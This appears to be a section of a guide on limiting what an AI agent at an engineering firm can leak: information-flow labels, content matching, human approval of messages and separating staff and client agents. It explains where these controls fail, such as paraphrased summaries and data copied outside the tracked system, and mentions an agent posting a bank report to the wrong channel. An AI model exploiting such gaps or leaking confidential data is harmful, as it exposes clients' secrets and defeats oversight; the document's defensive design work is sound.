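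Labels can spread until they block ordinary work. Suppose Larkfield's agent sends updates to ten clients in one session, reading each client's issued report and posting a summary in that client's channel. If the software treats everything the agent has read as a possible influence on everything it writes afterwards, the second summary carries labels from two clients' reports. The second client isn't allowed to read the first client's report, so the software refuses the post. It refuses the other eight for the same reason, so only the first update is posted.

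Larkfield could avoid this by starting a new session for each client, with no shared memory, so each summary carries only that client's label. This works for routine updates but not for tasks such as comparing costs across projects, where the agent needs all the files at once. That comparison should probably stay inside the firm anyway.

Software can also track data more precisely by matching the contents of each call against earlier data. PACE does this for protected values and can recognise a value after some changes of encoding, but it can't match paraphrases, translations or values split into pieces. A summary is a paraphrase, so PACE could lose the connection between the weld tests and the Slack post. Software that assumed all earlier data influenced every later call would keep that connection, but it would also block more messages that are harmless. The better choice depends on the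 task, though a firm protecting client secrets would usually do better to over-block.

A deeper problem is that a label records only that a file may have influenced a model's summary, not whether the summary contains the secret. From the same file, a model could write "The tests are finished," which probably reveals nothing a supplier shouldn't know, or "Three of the twelve welds failed," which reveals the result. FORGE's rules can call other software, including a classifier that judges the content, but the reliability of the decision then depends on how often the classifier is wrong.

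For many messages, Larkfield can avoid the question. When staff ask the agent to "tell the team when it's done", the agent can post a fixed sentence with a link to the report. Drive will check the permissions of anyone who opens the link, so the guest won't be able to read the file. This works only if the link isn't public and neither the file's title nor any preview reveals the result.

Labels also disappear when data leaves the tracked system. If an engineer copies the results from Drive into a new document in a browser, the gateway has no record of the copy. The agent might later read that document without receiving the "weld tests" label. Larkfield can reduce the risk by treating every file of unknown origin as readable only by staff, which matches the director's definition of protected data. It should also save the labels for files the agent creates, or they will be lost when the session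 ends. Larkfield's labels cannot control what a client does with a report after receiving it by email.

To test tracking, the administrator can put an invented fact, such as "the Eastgate bridge has 417 faulty bolts", in a protected test file. The administrator then asks the agent to post a summary of the file in a channel with a test guest, and checks whether the summary gives the guest that fact in any wording. An invented fact is more likely to survive summarising than a random string. A model may drop the string while still revealing the file's contents, so the string's absence wouldn't show that tracking had worked.

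### Approving a message or separating the services

When the software can't tell whether a message is safe, Larkfield can ask a person to approve it. FORGE can express this as a rule that refuses a protected action unless the graph contains an approval for it. The request for approval should show the exact message, the files it draws on and the outsiders who would read it. With that information, Mac might have noticed immediately that his bank report was going to the executive channel. The approval should also lapse if the message or the channel's members change before the agent posts.

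Human approval suits occasional decisions that depend on context, but people grow careless when they get many requests, as Anthropic's testers did. Labels that spread too widely would make this worse, because most requests would be about harmless messages.

The alternative is to limit which services one agent can combine. InternetUA relays advice to restrict agents' access to bank accounts and work chats. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that some US banks are blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts, even when customers have given the agents their login details, while the banks explore controlled forms of access. Denying an agent access to bank data prevents it from posting that data in Slack, but also from helping with a household budget.

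Larkfield could divide its agent's work between two agents:

| | Staff agent | Client agent |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | All project data | Issued reports and public files |
| Can write to | Internal folders, private repositories and staff-only channels | Client email and channels with guests |

The staff agent can read the weld tests and the client agent can post where the supplier's engineer would see the results, but neither can do both. A report passes from one to the other only when a manager issues it. This separation works however the model words a summary, because it doesn't depend on recognising the secret in the text.

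The two agents also need separate computers, memories and access tokens. If they shared a computer, the client agent might find the staff agent's files there, and Ancell's account of the Mac case suggests that this is a realistic concern. Even with this separation, the client agent could send one client's report to another, so each of its sessions should have access to only one client's reports.

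For a firm of Larkfield's size, I would separate the agents first, since this covers most routine work without any labels. A manager can approve the few messages that have to cross the boundary. Origin tracking is most useful here because it shows the manager which files a message came from, even when it can't detect whether the message reveals anything confidential.
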